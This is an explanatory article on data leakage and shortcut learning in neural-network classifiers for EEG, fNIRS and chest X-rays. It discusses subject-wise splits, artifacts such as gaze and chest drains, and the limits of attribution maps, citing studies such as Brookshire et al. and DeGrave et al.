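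Leaking splits are common. Of 63 papers that used deep learning to identify disorders from EEG, Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. They classed 39 as splitting by window, including papers that did not mention separating people. Kingphai and Moshfeghi, in *Mental Workload Assessment Using Deep Learning Models from EEG Signals*, reviewed 108 papers and warned that shuffling before the split inflates results. They recommended splitting the data chronologically or holding out whole sessions.

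### Why a leaking classifier can have a plausible map

The brain rhythms that neuroscientists study vary in strength from person to person, so a classifier can use them to recognise individuals. In this invented example, a classifier diagnoses four people from frontal theta alone.

| Person | Diagnosis | Frontal theta across windows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Patient | 28–32 |
| B | Healthy | 38–42 |
| C | Healthy | 48–52 |
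| D | Patient | 58–62 |

The patients and the healthy people both have an average frontal theta of 45, so higher theta does not indicate illness. But a network can learn to classify values between 35 and 55 as healthy and all others as patient. This rule is correct for every new window from these four people. The attribution would fall entirely on frontal theta, and masking that feature would confirm that the network depends on it. The network would classify a fifth person with a theta of 45 as healthy, whatever that person's diagnosis.

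The driving study shows that plausible features reveal little about leakage. In 2025, Khan and colleagues ranked the fNIRS features by how strongly they differed between workload levels. Most of the top 50 measured oxygenated blood, which they say agrees with earlier research. The ranking did not depend on how the data were split. With features chosen this way, the network was 97% accurate on shuffled windows but at most 54.8% on unseen participants.

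### When the test repeats the stimuli

Leakage can also come from showing participants the same pictures repeatedly. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* examines a public dataset in which ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times. The pictures belong to six categories, such as human faces and fruit or vegetables. If the same pictures appear in training and test data, a classifier can learn the brain's response to one particular face and still be scored as recognising faces in general. The abstract reports 16 affected publications, but the audit in the main text lists 18 of the 19 papers that use the dataset as affected.

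The researchers trained each model once and tested it on responses to familiar and new pictures. For eight models from the affected papers, accuracy was 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points higher on familiar pictures. The most affected model scored 51.3% on familiar pictures and 43.3% on new ones. Guessing would give 16.7%. On new pictures, all eight kept at least three quarters of their advantage over guessing, so this leak was much less serious than the one between windows of the same patient.

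The researchers then sorted the pictures into 12 meaningless groups, each with one picture from every real category. The same model identified the group 19.5% of the time for familiar pictures and 8.5% for new ones, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The brain's response to a particular picture is genuine visual activity, so an attribution map highlighting the back of the head could be both faithful and plausible even for these meaningless groups.

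### What each kind of test holds fixed

The table lists the main kinds of test roughly in order of how much they change.

| Test data | What stays the same as in training | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows from the same recordings | Nearly everything | Almost none | Near-copies, drift, identity |
| Later part of the same recordings | Person, session, electrode contact | Near-copies, fast drift | Contact, identity |
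| New session, same person | Person, task, equipment | Electrode contact, one day's drift | Personal habits, such as tensing the jaw |
| New person, same laboratory | Task, screen, equipment, often the order of conditions | Identity, personal habits | Common eye movements, muscle tension, screen cues, order effects |
| New task | Often the person and equipment | Cues from one screen or set of movements | Eye and muscle activity common to both tasks |
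| New device or site | Usually the task | Amplifier noise, cap layout, local procedures | Artifacts that people produce everywhere |

The test in a later row does not include the tests in earlier rows. For example, if the same people perform a new task, the test still uses people who were in the training data. Researchers can test both new people and a new site at once, but if accuracy falls, they won't know which change caused it.

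The second row is weaker than it may seem. In *MultiMental-IAS*, Gül, Singh and Naik (2026) recorded 23 people in a driving simulator in six induced states, including stressed, relaxed and drowsy. They trained networks on the first 70% of each recording and tested them on the last 15%, so no sample appeared in both. A network that used only an optical pulse sensor was 80.7% accurate on these later parts but 15.7% accurate on new drivers, where guessing would give 16.7%.

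Gül and colleagues explain that the sensor's signal level depends on its contact with the skin, which differs between recordings. When they subtracted the average from every window, accuracy fell to 47.0% on familiar drivers but rose to 31.2% on new ones. This is good evidence that the first network used signal level to identify recordings. Keeping the data in time order, as Kingphai and Moshfeghi suggest, is therefore not enough if each recording has a single label. Testing on whole held-out sessions is safer, provided each session contains every condition.

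### Shortcuts that transfer between people

Some shortcuts in the same dataset worked for every driver. Participants drove at night in nearly all the drowsy recordings and by day in nearly all the others. The computer took longer to draw the night scenes, so the software typically saved 11 samples a second instead of about 20. A network could have used the sampling rate to identify drowsiness in a driver who was not in the training data. Gül and colleagues noticed this and filtered all the recordings to the same range, 0 to 4 Hz.

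Gül and colleagues also gave a network information about the scene. On new drivers, a network that received only the car's movements was 40.8% accurate. Adding traffic density, the height of the sun, ambient light and snow raised this to 54.0%. These channels describe the simulation, not the driver, so the main results exclude them. A researcher who compared the networks only by accuracy on new people would have chosen the one with the shortcut.

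The filtered EEG could also contain a shared artifact. Two of the headband's four electrodes are on the forehead, and blinks are strong below 4 Hz. The drowsy recordings included behaviour the drivers were told to perform, such as slow blinking and nodding. On new drivers, the classifier using EEG alone was 25.9% accurate, and even this small advantage over guessing could come from the eyes or head movements.

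Eye voltage transfers well to new people because a glance shifts it in the same direction in everyone. Muscle tension also transfers well because the jaw and neck muscles are in much the same places in everyone. The folds of the cortex vary more, so the same brain activity can produce different scalp patterns in two people. Testing on new people can therefore favour the artifact over the brain signal.

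| The classifier relies on | Accuracy on people in the training data | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | 85% | 65% |
| Gaze | 80% | 78% |

If researchers choose between these classifiers by testing them on new people, they will choose the one that relies on gaze. This is why Širca and colleagues' models could contain eye-related signals even though they were always tested on unseen people.

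Differences between groups of patients can also carry over to new patients. In Brookshire and colleagues' data, the people with Alzheimer's disease were on average ten years older than the comparison group, and EEG changes with age. A network that estimated age would have beaten guessing on new patients without detecting the disease. In the seizure data, the researchers took the non-seizure windows from the start of each patient's recordings. Anything that changes over a long recording, such as electrode contact, could therefore have helped to identify seizures in new patients, and may account for some of the 65.1% accuracy.

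A classifier that is accurate on new people may still be exploiting artifacts. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* reports a mean balanced accuracy of 93.5% on people outside the training data. It also corrects an easily missed fault in the dataset, which used the same ID numbers in the folders for different diagnoses. Separating the participants properly rules out recognition of individuals, but the classifier could still be detecting a difference in muscle tension or medication between depressed and healthy people.

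### How to read a fall in accuracy

A classifier can also fail on new people because the genuine signal differs from person to person. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that their seizure detector may have used different patterns in different patients. Other researchers have built a separate detector for each patient, which requires many labelled recordings from that patient. Poor accuracy on other patients would not show that such a detector relies on an artifact.

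Comparing a new session with a new person narrows the possibilities.

| Accuracy in a new session, same person | Accuracy on a new person | What the classifier may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Electrode contact, or a brain signal that changes from day to day |
| Holds | Falls | A stable individual trait, in the brain or in how the person moves |
| Holds | Holds | Something people share, such as a brain response, gaze or a cue on the screen |

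Either brain activity or artifacts could explain the result in every row. Distinguishing between them requires a test where they would lead to different predictions, such as having drivers steer left while looking right.

Small test groups make the comparison harder. When the label is a diagnosis, each person effectively counts once, however many windows the recording provides. Aggul had 15,014 windows, but they came from the 121 children, so the best network's pooled balanced accuracy of 73.4% on unseen children had a 95% confidence interval of 65.6% to 80.4%. With 20 people in a test, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

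### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and tested them on X-rays from other sites. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2021 (Allen School, 2021).

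The training data were assembled in the same way as in the earlier papers. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of images from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks performed well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. For a perfect classifier, losing half its advantage over guessing would reduce the AUC from 1 to 0.75.

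DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. These networks also did well on their own data and poorly on the other set. The gap remained when they used simpler models. It also remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which makes a difference in severity a less likely explanation.

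Some attribution maps highlighted the lungs, and a reader who saw only those would have found them plausible. Others highlighted the side markers, image edges and heart outline, as the X-ray maps described earlier did. They also highlighted the diaphragm, and arrows that appeared only in the online collection. The maps therefore pointed to several possible shortcuts but did not show how much each one mattered.

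DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out whether the networks used these features. Swapping the left-right markers between positive and negative X-rays changed the outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image, which imitated a difference in patient positioning, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the borders. Networks could evidently learn genuine signs of the disease along with the shortcuts.

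Even the remaining performance in Spain may not have come from signs of the disease. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well in both datasets, and the difference in positioning was also present in both. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both sites, a network can use sex as a cue at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That estimate assumes the lost half came entirely from shortcuts, but different equipment could also have made genuine signs harder to recognise.

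Later COVID-19 studies show that what a map reveals depends heavily on how detailed it is. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* (2022), Grad-CAM highlighted lung lesions, and the AUC fell from 0.925 on internal data to 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. The model kept 70% to 80% of its advantage over guessing, more than in the 2020 experiment. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) compared Grad-CAM with a finer gradient map. Both highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but the finer map also showed tubes, monitor wires and written annotations.

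Medical equipment can be a shortcut at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in the X-ray predicts the diagnosis wherever that treatment is standard. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance on two large American collections fell when images with drains were excluded. A classifier that relies on drains is of little use for finding untreated patients, but a test at another hospital could miss this shortcut because the patients there have drains too.

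Shortcuts are still a problem in medical imaging. In 2025, for example, Achara and colleagues measured reliance on patients' sex. Testing at a new hospital would expose this reliance only if the link between sex and the label was weaker or reversed there.
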